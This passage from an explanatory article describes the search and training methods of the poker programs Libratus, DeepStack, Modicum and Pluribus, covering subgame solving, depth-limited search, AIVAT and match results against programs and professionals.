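One change accounts for mistakes the opponent must already have made. A two and a seven of different suits is usually considered the worst starting hand in two-player hold'em, and a player should fold it at once. The older methods still protected against an opponent holding it in later betting rounds. Libratus raises the payment for such a hand by the amount the opponent gave up to get there, so it can defend better against hands the opponent is more likely to hold. In the coin game, an opponent with heads gives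 up 50 cents by playing on instead of selling. Raising the payment for heads to 50 cents makes Maxmargin guess heads half the time.

If chance can lead to several subgames after a mistake, the program must not use the whole allowance in each, because the opponent's total gain may then exceed the amount lost through the original mistake.

The other change was to the payments. Older methods used the most that the opponent could win against the blueprint, which guaranteed that the new strategy was no more exploitable but made it overcautious. Libratus used estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played well. In the coin game, the correct values of playing on are 50 cents with heads and −50 cents with tails. With those payments, the only strategy that keeps the opponent from earning more than these values is the best one, guessing heads a quarter of the time.

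| Method | Program guesses heads | Opponent's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin, allowing for the missed sale | 50% | $0.25 |
| Safe solving with exact values | 25% | $0 |

### How much worse the new strategy can be

Estimates can be wrong, so the new strategy may turn out more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on this for two-player zero-sum games. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames being solved. Suppose that, for every hand the opponent might hold, the estimate of what it would earn against $\sigma^*$ is off by at most $\Delta$. If $\sigma'$ is the strategy that safe solving produces, then

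$$\text{exp}(\sigma')\le\text{exp}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta.$$

The bound has a factor of 2 because estimates can be too low for some hands and too high for others. If an estimate is too low by $\Delta$, even $\sigma^*$ lets the opponent win $\Delta$ more than the payment. The solver minimizes the largest such excess across all hands, so the excess is at most $\Delta$ for any hand. But another hand's payment may already be too high by $\Delta$, so the opponent can earn up to $2\Delta$ more with that hand than against $\sigma^*$. Since $\sigma^*$ is at least as good as the blueprint, the new strategy is also at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the blueprint.

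The theorem assumes an exact solution of the subgame, and its guarantee might not hold if hands are grouped inside the subgame. Libratus did not group hands there. But nobody knows how large $\Delta$ was for its estimates, so the theorem gives no figure for Libratus's exploitability in no-limit hold'em.

When a hand first reached the third betting round, Libratus used unsafe solving once, then switched to safe solving for the rest of the hand. Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe solving for the first step because it often works well in practice and needs less information from the blueprint.

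### Replying to unexpected bets

Older programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to a size in their abstraction. Libratus instead solved a new subgame that started after the actual bet. In this subgame, the fixed payment for each hand is the value of the opponent's best action in the existing abstraction. The opponent should then gain nothing by betting a size outside the abstraction, whatever their hand, as long as the estimates are accurate.

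The new solution replaces the old strategy for the rest of the hand. If the opponent makes another unexpected bet, the program repeats the process from there, which is why Brown and Sandholm call it nested subgame solving. In practice, Libratus solved a new subgame every time the opponent bet after the second round, even when the bet size was expected.

Solving during play also let Libratus vary its bet sizes. At the first subgame of each hand, it increased or decreased all of them by a random percentage of up to 8%, so its opponents faced slightly different sizes from hand to hand. Sandholm and Brown say it could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, while people mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot.

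### Repairing the blueprint overnight

Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets to sizes in its blueprint on the first two rounds. To reduce the resulting errors, the self-improver picked three bet sizes each day from those the four professionals had used on the first round, favouring sizes that they used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It picked three because the available computers could usually solve that many well enough in 24 hours. By morning, Libratus could add the finished replies to its blueprint.

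If the self-improver attempted three repairs a day for 20 days, each repair took about 50,000 core hours, four times as many as Pluribus's entire blueprint. A first-round bet can be followed by any board cards, so the program has to compute replies for a large part of the game.

Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of the game to repair. It then looked for an equilibrium strategy there, rather than trying to exploit the players' habits. It never used their cards, even when they showed them. When solving for a new bet size, it usually let the imaginary opponent choose a standard bet instead, so it did not assume that the opponent would always choose the new one. It used a riskier version without that alternative only against a player who bet the new size most of the time.

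According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, Les said that the team would find a weakness, but "as the time went on, those exploits just disappeared". The professionals also began to play more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus could search. It is hard to say how much the repairs mattered, because Brown and Sandholm's tests against another program measured the blueprint and subgame solving but not the self-improver.

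### What search added in tests

To measure exploitability exactly, Brown and Sandholm used versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds and only a few bet sizes. The program solved a subgame once, on reaching the last round. These are the results in mbb/game:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
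| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Maxmargin | 43.4 | 19.5 | 234 |
| Safe solving with both changes | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable in the large two-round game, but it was the best method in the table by a wide margin in the small one. The games had the same cards and rounds and differed only in how many bets they allowed, so it would be hard to predict where unsafe solving will fail. A better blueprint doesn't prevent the failure either, because it happened with the most detailed card grouping the researchers tried, while unsafe solving had helped in the same game with coarser groups.

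Safe solving reduced exploitability by a factor of four to five in all three games. The version in the last row also treats each payment as uncertain, so that the solver doesn't rely on its exact value. In the three-round game, most of the improvement over Maxmargin came from using estimates for the payments, which alone reduced exploitability to 76.4. That supports giving up the older guarantee, although in the large two-round game estimates alone did worse than Maxmargin, with an exploitability of 30.1.

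A separate experiment tested replies to unexpected bets. The opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. Neither side grouped any hands, so the missing bet caused all the damage.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Rounding it to a known size | 1,465 |
| Nested unsafe solving | 148 |
| Nested safe solving | 119 |

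Nested safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of 12 compared with the randomized pseudo-harmonic mapping, the best rounding method available at the time. Most of that gain came from replying to the actual bet instead of a rounded one, since even the unsafe version of nested solving cut exploitability tenfold.

### Matches against Baby Tartanian8

In full no-limit hold'em, the researchers tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program and the winner of the 2016 competition. The results show how much Libratus won, with 95% confidence intervals:

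| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, dropping rarely used actions on the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full subgame solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint took 6 million core hours to compute but was no stronger than the older program. Subgame solving improved the result by 71 mbb/game, with a margin of error of about 32 if the two matches were independent. Dropping rarely used actions also seemed to help, but it makes a strategy more predictable, and the full program did not drop them on the last two rounds.

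Letting Libratus use other bet sizes added only 4 mbb/game to its win rate, far less than the statistical error. Baby Tartanian8 had to round those sizes, and the experiment with the missing bet suggests that rounding should have made it lose a lot. But Libratus was not trying to exploit Baby Tartanian8 in particular, so the rounding may have made little difference.

The competition also limited Baby Tartanian8, allowing only 200 gigabytes of storage and too little processing for elaborate search during play, as Sandholm explains in UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*. So the matches show that Libratus with search could beat a strong program without it, but not how it would have done against another program that searched. Still, 63 mbb/game was a large margin for the time, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals in the competition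 by 12 and 24 mbb/game.

### The match against professionals

Libratus played its match from 11 to 30 January 2017 at a casino in Pittsburgh, against Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The players shared $200,000. Each received at least $20,000, and the rest was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. As in Claudico's match, the organizers paired the players and reversed the cards. Between sessions, the players studied the program's play together.

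After 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by 1,766,250 chips. Dividing this by the number of hands and the 100-chip big blind gives the reported margin of 147 mbb/game, so the reversed cards were the only correction for luck.

Brown said that Libratus needed to win by 77 mbb/game for the result to be statistically significant. If he meant the usual 95% level, the confidence interval runs from about 70 to 224. The margin is then 3.7 standard errors above zero, which matches the reported probability of 0.0002 that luck alone would produce such a result. (The 0.5% given by the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center doesn't fit these numbers.)

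Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually, but those results are less certain. The table assumes that each played 30,000 hands:

| Player | Chips lost | Loss (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 |
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 |

Each player played only a quarter of the hands, so the margin of error for his individual result doubles to about 154 mbb/game. Les and Chou lost by more than that, but McAulay and Kim did not. Kim's result in particular is consistent with him being as good as Libratus, or better.

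These calculations treat the hands as independent, but they were not, because the players changed their approach during the match and Libratus changed its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and say they give the confidence figures to provide some intuition for the role of luck. They consider 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands an unambiguous victory. That seems right for the four players as a group, since the 95% interval would have to be almost twice as wide as calculated to include zero.

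## How can a program look only a few moves ahead when cards are hidden?

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand. This took too much computation in the first two rounds, so it needed a detailed precomputed strategy, called a blueprint, for them. A program that could stop searching after a few moves could search earlier in the hand and use a much rougher blueprint.

Chess programs look a few moves ahead, then estimate how good each resulting position is if both sides play well from there. When cards are hidden, this method can fail even if every estimate is exactly right.

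### Why chess-style search fails

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors played in turn, where player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret until player 2 has chosen. Suppose player 1's program looks one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will reply with the equilibrium strategy, playing each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors would then each win, lose and tie equally often, so all three are worth zero and the program may as well play rock every time. But an opponent who notices this can switch to paper and win every game.

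The mistake is to treat player 2's strategy as fixed. Rock is worth zero only while player 2 chooses at random, and player 2 has no reason to keep doing that once player 1 always plays rock.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a program that chooses evenly among moves of equal value would find the right strategy by luck. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* therefore uses a version where the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. All three moves are again worth zero against this strategy, so the search cannot recover those percentages. A program that chose evenly would lose an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always played rock.

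Bluffing in poker has the same problem. Against an opponent who calls at the equilibrium rate, a bluff earns nothing on average, the same as giving up. A chess-style search could therefore choose to bluff with every weak hand, and the opponent could then profit by always calling.

### DeepStack's answer: values that depend on beliefs

One solution is to let the value of a position depend on how the players might have got there. In the version with doubled stakes, suppose player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. If player 2 makes the best reply, player 1's average result is

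$$V(r,p,s)=\min\{\,p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2(r-p)\,\}.$$

The three terms are player 1's results against rock, paper and scissors. $V$ is −1 if player 1 always plays rock, −1/3 for an even split, and 0 at the equilibrium. No strategy can raise $V$ above 0, because the first two terms and half of the third always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A search that uses $V$ instead of three fixed zeros finds the equilibrium.

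*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to two-player no-limit hold'em. When the program's search reaches its depth limit, a neural network takes the pot size, the board cards and the probability that each player holds each possible hand, and estimates what every hand is worth to each player. These probabilities change as the search changes its strategy, so the program has to run the network again on every pass.

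DeepStack has no blueprint. It keeps only two lists during a hand: how likely it would be to hold each pair of cards given its play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each pair. Whenever it has to act, it does the following:

1. It solves the game from the current position, usually to the end of the betting round, with the network supplying the values beyond that. The list of the opponent's expected winnings serves as the fixed payments in a form of safe subgame solving.
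2. It picks an action from the solution and discards the rest of the strategy.
3. It updates both lists to reflect the action it took. When a new board card appears, it removes the hands that are no longer possible and looks up the opponent's values for that card.

The lists don't change when the opponent acts. DeepStack solves again from the new position, so it never has to round an unfamiliar bet size to a known one.

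At the first decision, stopping the search early reduces the game from $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which leaves about $10^7$ decision points. One consumer graphics card can solve a game of that size in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is less than $\varepsilon$ and each search runs for $T$ passes, the strategy's exploitability is less than

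$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. This shows that the method works in principle, but considering only a few bet sizes breaks the guarantee. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* adds that the program carried forward the opponent's values from self-play rather than the best-response values in the proof, because they usually worked better in small tests.

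### What it cost to learn the values

To train the networks, the researchers generated random poker situations, solved each one, and used the solutions as examples. They started with situations on the turn, the third betting round, and solved them to the end of the hand. They could then solve situations on the flop, the round before, by stopping at the turn and using the turn network for the rest. A third network sped up play before the flop.

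| Network | Situations | How the researchers computed the values |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | 6,144 processor cores, over 175 core years |
| Flop | 1 million | 20 graphics processors, half a processor year in total |
| End of the preflop | 10 million | Averaging the flop network's output over all 22,100 flops |

Solving the turn examples alone took about 1.5 million core hours, or ten days on all 6,144 cores. This is about nine minutes on one core per example. Training each network on the solved examples took only two days on a single graphics processor, so nearly all of the computation went into solving the examples.

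The network needs so many training examples partly because CFR tries many bad strategies on its way to a good one. The network has to give sensible values for the odd combinations of hands these strategies produce, as well as for those that arise in good play. The researchers therefore generated the hand probabilities at random, using a procedure designed to cover a wide range of possibilities.

The flop network probably needed more training examples. Its average error was about four times as large on new situations as on the training situations, which suggests that it had partly memorized the training situations.

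### DeepStack against people

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The researchers recruited them through the International Federation of Poker, asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three players who finished. Only 11 played all 3,000 hands.

Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 220. The AIVAT correction for luck changed its win rate only slightly, to 486, but reduced the margin of error to 40. Against the 11 players who finished, DeepStack won 394 mbb/game on average and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the 11, Martin Sturc, lost 70 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 119.

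These margins are several times Libratus's 147 mbb/game, but Libratus played specialists in the two-player game. DeepStack's opponents only had to say they were professional poker players when they registered, and most of them had no prize to play for once they fell behind.

### Was DeepStack stronger than earlier programs?

Sandholm and Brown, DeepStack's rivals at Carnegie Mellon, argued that beating these players did not show that DeepStack was better than existing programs. In their online question session in December 2017, they pointed out that nobody had published a result of DeepStack beating any earlier program. They said that Baby Tartanian8 had been available for a match during DeepStack's study against human players, and that the DeepStack team had refused another offer to play that month. They saw no sign that DeepStack was even the second-best program.

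The DeepStack researchers argued that such matches are a poor test of their goal, low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against a player who nearly always chooses rock, even though that player is extremely easy to beat. The researchers instead tested DeepStack with local best response, which had won more than 3,000 mbb/game from each of four competition programs. It lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb/game in all four settings, including one that focused on bets on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its networks.

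That is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the large weaknesses of the older programs, but a program without them can still lose to another program.

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) later rebuilt DeepStack in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*. Their copy beat local best response by 536 mbb/game, but over 150,000 hands it lost by 63 mbb/game to Slumbot, which does not search at all. The standard error was 40, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 141 to a win of about 15, and the loss could be due to luck. Still, if DeepStack had been much stronger than earlier programs, its copy should have won.

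The copy differed from the original on the last round, where it used an extra network because the published description didn't explain how DeepStack grouped hands. Its turn and flop networks were more accurate than DeepStack's, and its opening decisions were similar, so it was probably not much weaker. Brown was a co-author, but the paper also makes the strongest case for DeepStack's method.

The same researchers improved the method and called the new program Supremus. It beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/game, with a standard error of 44, and local best response by 951 mbb/game. They trained it on five times as many flop examples as DeepStack and twice as many turn examples, and added a network for the last round. Its search considered more bet sizes, ran more than six times as fast as DeepStack's on the same set of bets, and used a better version of CFR that needed fewer passes. So DeepStack's approach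 could produce a very strong program, but doing so took even more training examples.

Zarick and colleagues also reviewed the records of DeepStack's matches and found that many of its human opponents played far from what professionals consider sound strategy, which supports the rivals' view of the human results. There is good evidence that DeepStack had low exploitability on this test, but not that it could beat the best programs of its time.

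### Letting the opponent choose how to play on

In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos proposed a solution that needs less computation. When the search reaches its limit, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, so each position at that limit has a separate value for each strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, the search stops after player 1's move. If player 2 can continue with rock, paper or scissors, the values for player 1 are:

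| Player 1's move | Player 2 continues with rock | With paper | With scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Always playing rock no longer looks safe, because player 2 can choose the paper column. Solving this small game gives the correct mix of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. The numbers in the table stay the same however player 1 plays, so the program can calculate them once before the search.

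Player 2 must choose the same continuation in all situations that look the same to player 2. Without this rule, player 2 could answer each hidden move with whatever beats it. Rock would then lose 1 while paper and scissors would each lose 2, so the program would go back to always playing rock.

Three continuations cover every possible reply in this game, but covering every reply would be impossible in poker. One alternative is to bias a strategy the program already has in different directions. Suppose player 2's blueprint is the equilibrium, and one continuation multiplies the probability of paper by five. After rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, player 2 plays paper 77% of the time, rock 15% and scissors 8%. Against this continuation, player 1 loses 0.62 on average with rock, breaks even with paper and wins 1.23 with scissors.

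If player 2 can choose only between the blueprint and this paper-heavy version, the search rules out always playing rock. It still allows always playing scissors, which would lose 2 points a game to an opponent who played rock. Adding rock-heavy and scissors-heavy versions leaves the equilibrium as the only solution. The continuations don't have to be good strategies, but together they must punish every kind of imbalance.

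The general argument is short. Let $\sigma_1^*$ be an equilibrium strategy for the program, and suppose the program must follow it everywhere beyond the search limit. The search chooses a strategy $\sigma_S$ for the part before the limit, while the opponent may play anything anywhere. For a search from the start of the game, the program's best guaranteed result is

$$\max_{\sigma_S}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1\bigl((\sigma_S,\sigma_1^*),\sigma_2\bigr)=v,$$

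where $v$ is what the program can expect in equilibrium. It can get $v$ by following $\sigma_1^*$ before the limit too. It can't guarantee more, because no strategy for the whole game guarantees more than $v$. Any solution to the search must therefore be part of an equilibrium strategy. A search that starts later also needs limits on what the opponent can gain by entering it, as in safe subgame solving.

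For this, the program needs only the amount each opposing strategy would win against $\sigma_1^*$ from every position at the depth limit, not $\sigma_1^*$ itself. In practice, it estimates these values from its blueprint and considers only a few opposing strategies. Even a few give the opponent many options, because the opponent chooses among them separately in each situation they can distinguish. With ten strategies and 100 such situations, there are $10^{100}$ possible combinations.

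Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested how many continuations a program needs in a version of hold'em that ends after the second round. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, which the blueprint did not include. With one continuation, searching did worse than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. With more, searching did clearly better, and with 16 it did almost as well as if the blueprint had included the bet. A search to the end of the game would have done slightly better, but it would have been about 10,000 times larger.

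### Modicum

To test the method in full no-limit hold'em, they built Modicum, a program that could run on a laptop. Computing its blueprint took 700 core hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. It played on a four-core processor and took an average of 20 seconds per hand.

Modicum searched to the end of the current round in the first two rounds and to the end of the hand after that. At the end of the first round, the opponent could choose from ten continuations. The researchers started this list with the blueprint, then repeatedly solved the search and added a strong reply to the solution. At the end of the second round, the opponent could choose from four: the blueprint and three versions of it biased towards folding, calling and raising. The program estimated their values by playing out sample hands.

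Modicum played Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker competition. The results are in mbb/game with 95% margins of error:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |
| **Core hours to compute the opponent's strategy** | 2 million | 250,000 |
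| **Memory the opponent's strategy needed** | 18 TB | 2 TB |

Modicum's blueprint took about 1/2,900 as many core hours to compute as Baby Tartanian8's strategy and 1/360 as many as Slumbot's. Unlike those two programs, Modicum also searches during play, which took about 80 core seconds per hand. Even over a million hands, those searches would take only about 22,000 core hours, less than a tenth of what Slumbot's strategy took, so Modicum would still use less computation in total.

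Modicum's wins were narrow, though, and most of its improvement over the blueprint against Baby Tartanian8 came from search with a single continuation. Offering several continuations added another 16 mbb/game in that match, which is more than chance would explain, and 12 against Slumbot, which is within the margin of error.

Local best response also lost to Modicum, by 570 mbb/game in one setting and by 1,377 mbb/game in another that used bet sizes missing from Modicum's blueprint. The researchers thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, and it never played people.

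Modicum needed less than 1,000 core hours to produce its values, while DeepStack needed over a million. DeepStack had to solve millions of separate games to learn what hands are worth under any beliefs about the players' cards, whereas Modicum only had to evaluate a few strategies against one blueprint. Finding an equilibrium in a large game takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as finding the best reply to a known strategy.

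DeepStack's approach has the advantage of needing no blueprint, so it can be used when nobody has a good strategy to start from. Modicum's values are only as good as its blueprint, and each added continuation makes its searches take longer.

Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that the two methods fit into one mathematical framework. Offering a few continuations amounts to using a value function that is correct only if the opponent keeps to those continuations. In their experiments with value networks on three games, search produced strategies with low exploitability only when the network was close to optimal.

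### How Pluribus changed the method

DeepStack's approach becomes even more expensive with more players, because the values depend on what everyone might hold. Pluribus therefore used continuation strategies, but let every player still in the hand choose one, including Pluribus itself. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, and each has the same four options:

- the blueprint
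- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of calling multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of every raise multiplied by five

In each case, the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding folds 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. An action that the blueprint never takes still has a probability of zero, so any good move missing from the blueprint is also missing from these versions.

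Players can also randomize among the four options. With three players left, the options form 64 combinations at each position where the search stops. Pluribus treats the choice of option as one more action in the game and finds good choices with the same sampling form of CFR that it used for the blueprint.

In Modicum, only the opponent could choose, while the program had to follow its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm found that this made the program too defensive. The opponent can profit from having more options because a real blueprint, unlike an exact equilibrium, has weaknesses. If the blueprint folds too often on later rounds, for example, an opponent who raises more might gain an average of 50 chips per hand. The search then subtracts 50 chips from the value of every line of play that continues past its limit, so the program folds hands that it should play. If the program can switch to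 calling more often, the extra raises stop being profitable and the loss shrinks or disappears.

To correct for this, Modicum had made the opponent's alternatives less valuable. Brown and Sandholm say that letting the program choose as well is simpler and works better, although they did not measure the difference separately. Both approaches are sound in theory for two-player games but have no guarantee with six players.

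Like unsafe subgame solving, Pluribus also assumed at the start of each search that its opponents had played as its own strategy would have up to that point. This was risky, but it made the search about four times as fast, because players fold most hands early in six-player poker and the program could ignore those hands. To limit the risk, Pluribus always searched from the start of the current betting round, even when players had already acted in it. This allowed for opponents having used a different strategy at any point in that round. Pluribus kept its own earlier decisions fixed, but only for the hand it actually held.

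Pluribus stopped its searches early only in the first two betting rounds. A search in the first round stopped at the end of that round. If more than two players had reached the second round, a search there stopped at the end of the round or after the second raise, whichever came first. All other searches ran to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm think that useful search in the second round with more than three players would probably have been infeasible without stopping early, and they estimate that stopping early reduced the computation and memory needed at least 100,000-fold.

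## How was Pluribus trained on one server, and how strong was it?

Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint, its coarse strategy for the whole game, through about eight days of self-play on a single server. The server was a large-memory node of Bridges, the supercomputer they had also used for Libratus. It had four 16-core processors and 3 terabytes of memory, of which the program used less than 512 gigabytes. They reported using 12,400 core hours and estimated the cost at about $144, or 1.2 cents per core hour, at 2019 prices for spot instances, which are spare cloud machines rented at a discount.

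### The training run

The program used the sampling form of CFR, with settings that changed during the run:

| Minutes since the start | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 400 | Reduced the weight of earlier passes every ten minutes (linear weighting) |
| From 200 | Skipped actions with very negative regret in 95% of passes (pruning) |
| From 800 | Recorded the average strategy for the first betting round, and saved a copy of the current strategy for later rounds every 200 minutes |
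| About 11,600 | Finished |

Linear weighting applied only to the first 3.5% of the run, but it cut the weight of the first ten minutes to about a fortieth. After that, further reweighting wasn't worth the time the multiplications took.

In 95% of passes, the program skipped any action whose total regret had fallen below −300 million, except on the last betting round or when the action would immediately end the hand. In the other 5%, it tried every action, so that a skipped action could recover if it had become useful. Regrets could not fall below −310 million, so a skipped action was never more than 10 million below the threshold. This floor also let the program store regrets as four-byte integers without overflow.

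Brown and Sandholm suspect that linear weighting made training about three times as fast and that their changes to the pruning used in Libratus doubled the speed. The first estimate comes from tests on parts of the two-player game. They did not measure either effect in six-player training.

Pluribus saved memory during training in two ways. With six players, CFR's average strategy has no proven advantage over its latest one, so the program kept a running average only for the first betting round. For the later rounds, the researchers averaged the copies saved on disk, which must have numbered just over 50. This nearly halved the memory needed. The program also set aside memory for a betting sequence only when it first came up, and only 414 million of the 665 million possible sequences ever did. Brown and Sandholm say this reduced memory use by more than half, although going by the counts alone,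 the saving would be 38%.

The machine that would play the matches also limited the blueprint's size, because a compressed copy had to fit in its 128 gigabytes of memory with room left for the search. A more detailed blueprint would have played better but needed more memory or slowed the search.

### One hand in play

During matches, Pluribus ran on two 14-core processors. When an opponent raised before the flop, Pluribus normally took its response straight from the blueprint, rounding the raise to a nearby size if necessary. It searched before the flop only if the raise was more than 100 chips away from every size in the blueprint and at most four players were left.

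When the flop comes, Pluribus works out which cards each player is likely to hold. Each of the 1,326 possible pairs starts with the same probability. Pluribus then applies Bayes' rule, using its own strategy $\sigma$ as a model of how the player would have acted with each hand $h$:

$$P(h\mid a)=\frac{P(h)\,\sigma(a\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,\sigma(a\mid h')}.$$

For example, suppose the blueprint would always make this raise with 200 of the pairs, half the time with another 100, and never with the others. After the raise, each of the 200 pairs has a probability of 1/250, each of the 100 has a probability of 1/500, and the rest have a probability of zero. Pluribus makes the same calculation for its own cards, because its opponents cannot see them.

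Pluribus then searches for a strategy that covers every hand it might hold, and afterwards looks up the action for the hand it has. If it planned only for its actual cards, its bets would reveal them. One search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

If an opponent bets a size that the search did not include, Pluribus has to search again, and the new solution might be inconsistent with the actions it has already taken. For example, if two actions are equally good, the first search may have chosen one while the second always chooses the other. The second search would then not produce a sensible strategy for the position Pluribus is in. To prevent this, Pluribus fixes the probabilities of the actions it has already taken with its actual hand.

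When the turn card comes, Pluribus again updates its estimates of what each player holds, now using the strategy from its last search instead of the blueprint, and searches to the end of the hand. It plays the strategy from the final pass of each search, because the average over all passes still includes some bad actions from early passes. Against copies of itself, it took about 20 seconds per hand, roughly half the time professionals take.

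### Why it searched without a safety guarantee

This method's weakness is its assumption that opponents have played as Pluribus would. In the example, an opponent who raised with a pair outside the 300 holds cards to which Pluribus assigns zero probability. Safe subgame solving avoids this assumption, but it would have taken about four times as long, and its guarantees apply only to two-player games. Brown and Sandholm say that safe solving tends to lose to careful unsafe search in direct matches.

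Brown and Sandholm expected the danger from unsafe search to be small because each search starts just after new board cards appear, and unsafe search from such points usually produced strategies with low exploitability in two-player experiments. But it had failed badly in one of their tests of Libratus's methods, and no comparable measurement exists for six players.

### How AIVAT reduces the effect of luck

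The researchers scored the matches with AIVAT, the correction for luck that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed for short matches.

Besides the luck of the cards, it removes some of the luck in the program's own random choices, because their probabilities are known. Suppose Pluribus has a worthless hand, which it bluffs with 100 chips half the time and gives up otherwise, and the opponent happens to hold a hand they will call with. Pluribus's strategy loses 50 chips on average, but whether it loses 100 or nothing in a given hand is luck.

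Let $\hat v(a^*)$ be the actual result after the chosen action $a^*$, and let $\tilde v(a)$ be an estimate, made in advance, of what each action is worth. AIVAT replaces the result with

$$\hat v(a^*)-\tilde v(a^*)+\sum_a\sigma(a)\,\tilde v(a).$$

If the estimates are −100 for bluffing and 0 for giving up, the corrected result is −50 either way, which removes this source of luck. If the estimate for bluffing is wrong, say −60, the corrected results are −70 and −30, which still average −50 and vary less than the original −100 and 0. Poor estimates therefore make AIVAT less effective but don't favour either side, because the amounts subtracted and added are equal on average.

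AIVAT also averages over the other hands the program could have held. Opponents could not see its cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever hand it held, and the program's strategy gives the probability of reaching that point with each hand.

In a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4, so reaching the same precision took about a tenth as many hands. Burch and colleagues got this result with estimates from a very crude version of the game. An older method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

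AIVAT cannot correct for the choices of human players, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each action. It can therefore give a fairly precise result for Pluribus, but not for each human player.

### Five professionals and one Pluribus

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Brown and Sandholm recruited 13 players, each of whom had won at least a million dollars at poker, and chose five each day from those available. The professionals played online under fixed aliases. They knew which player was Pluribus but not who the others were. They had no time limit and usually played at least four tables at once.

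The human players shared $50,000. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their results after a correction for luck. The prize money was about 350 times the cost of computing the blueprint.

Pluribus won 48 mbb/game after the AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was ahead (a one-sided test) and found a probability of 0.028 that luck alone would produce such a result. The usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97, so it just includes zero.

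The players completed 13 extra hands, which Brown and Sandholm excluded because they had planned for 10,000. Including those hands would have raised the result to 51 mbb/game. This probably explains why the announcement from Facebook AI (2019), where Brown worked by then, gives a probability of 0.021.

Pluribus actually lost chips in this experiment, at a rate of 70 mbb/game with a standard error of 88, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The gap between −70 and the AIVAT-corrected result of 48 is about 1.3 of those standard errors, so bad luck could easily explain it. But the evidence for a win in this experiment depends entirely on AIVAT.

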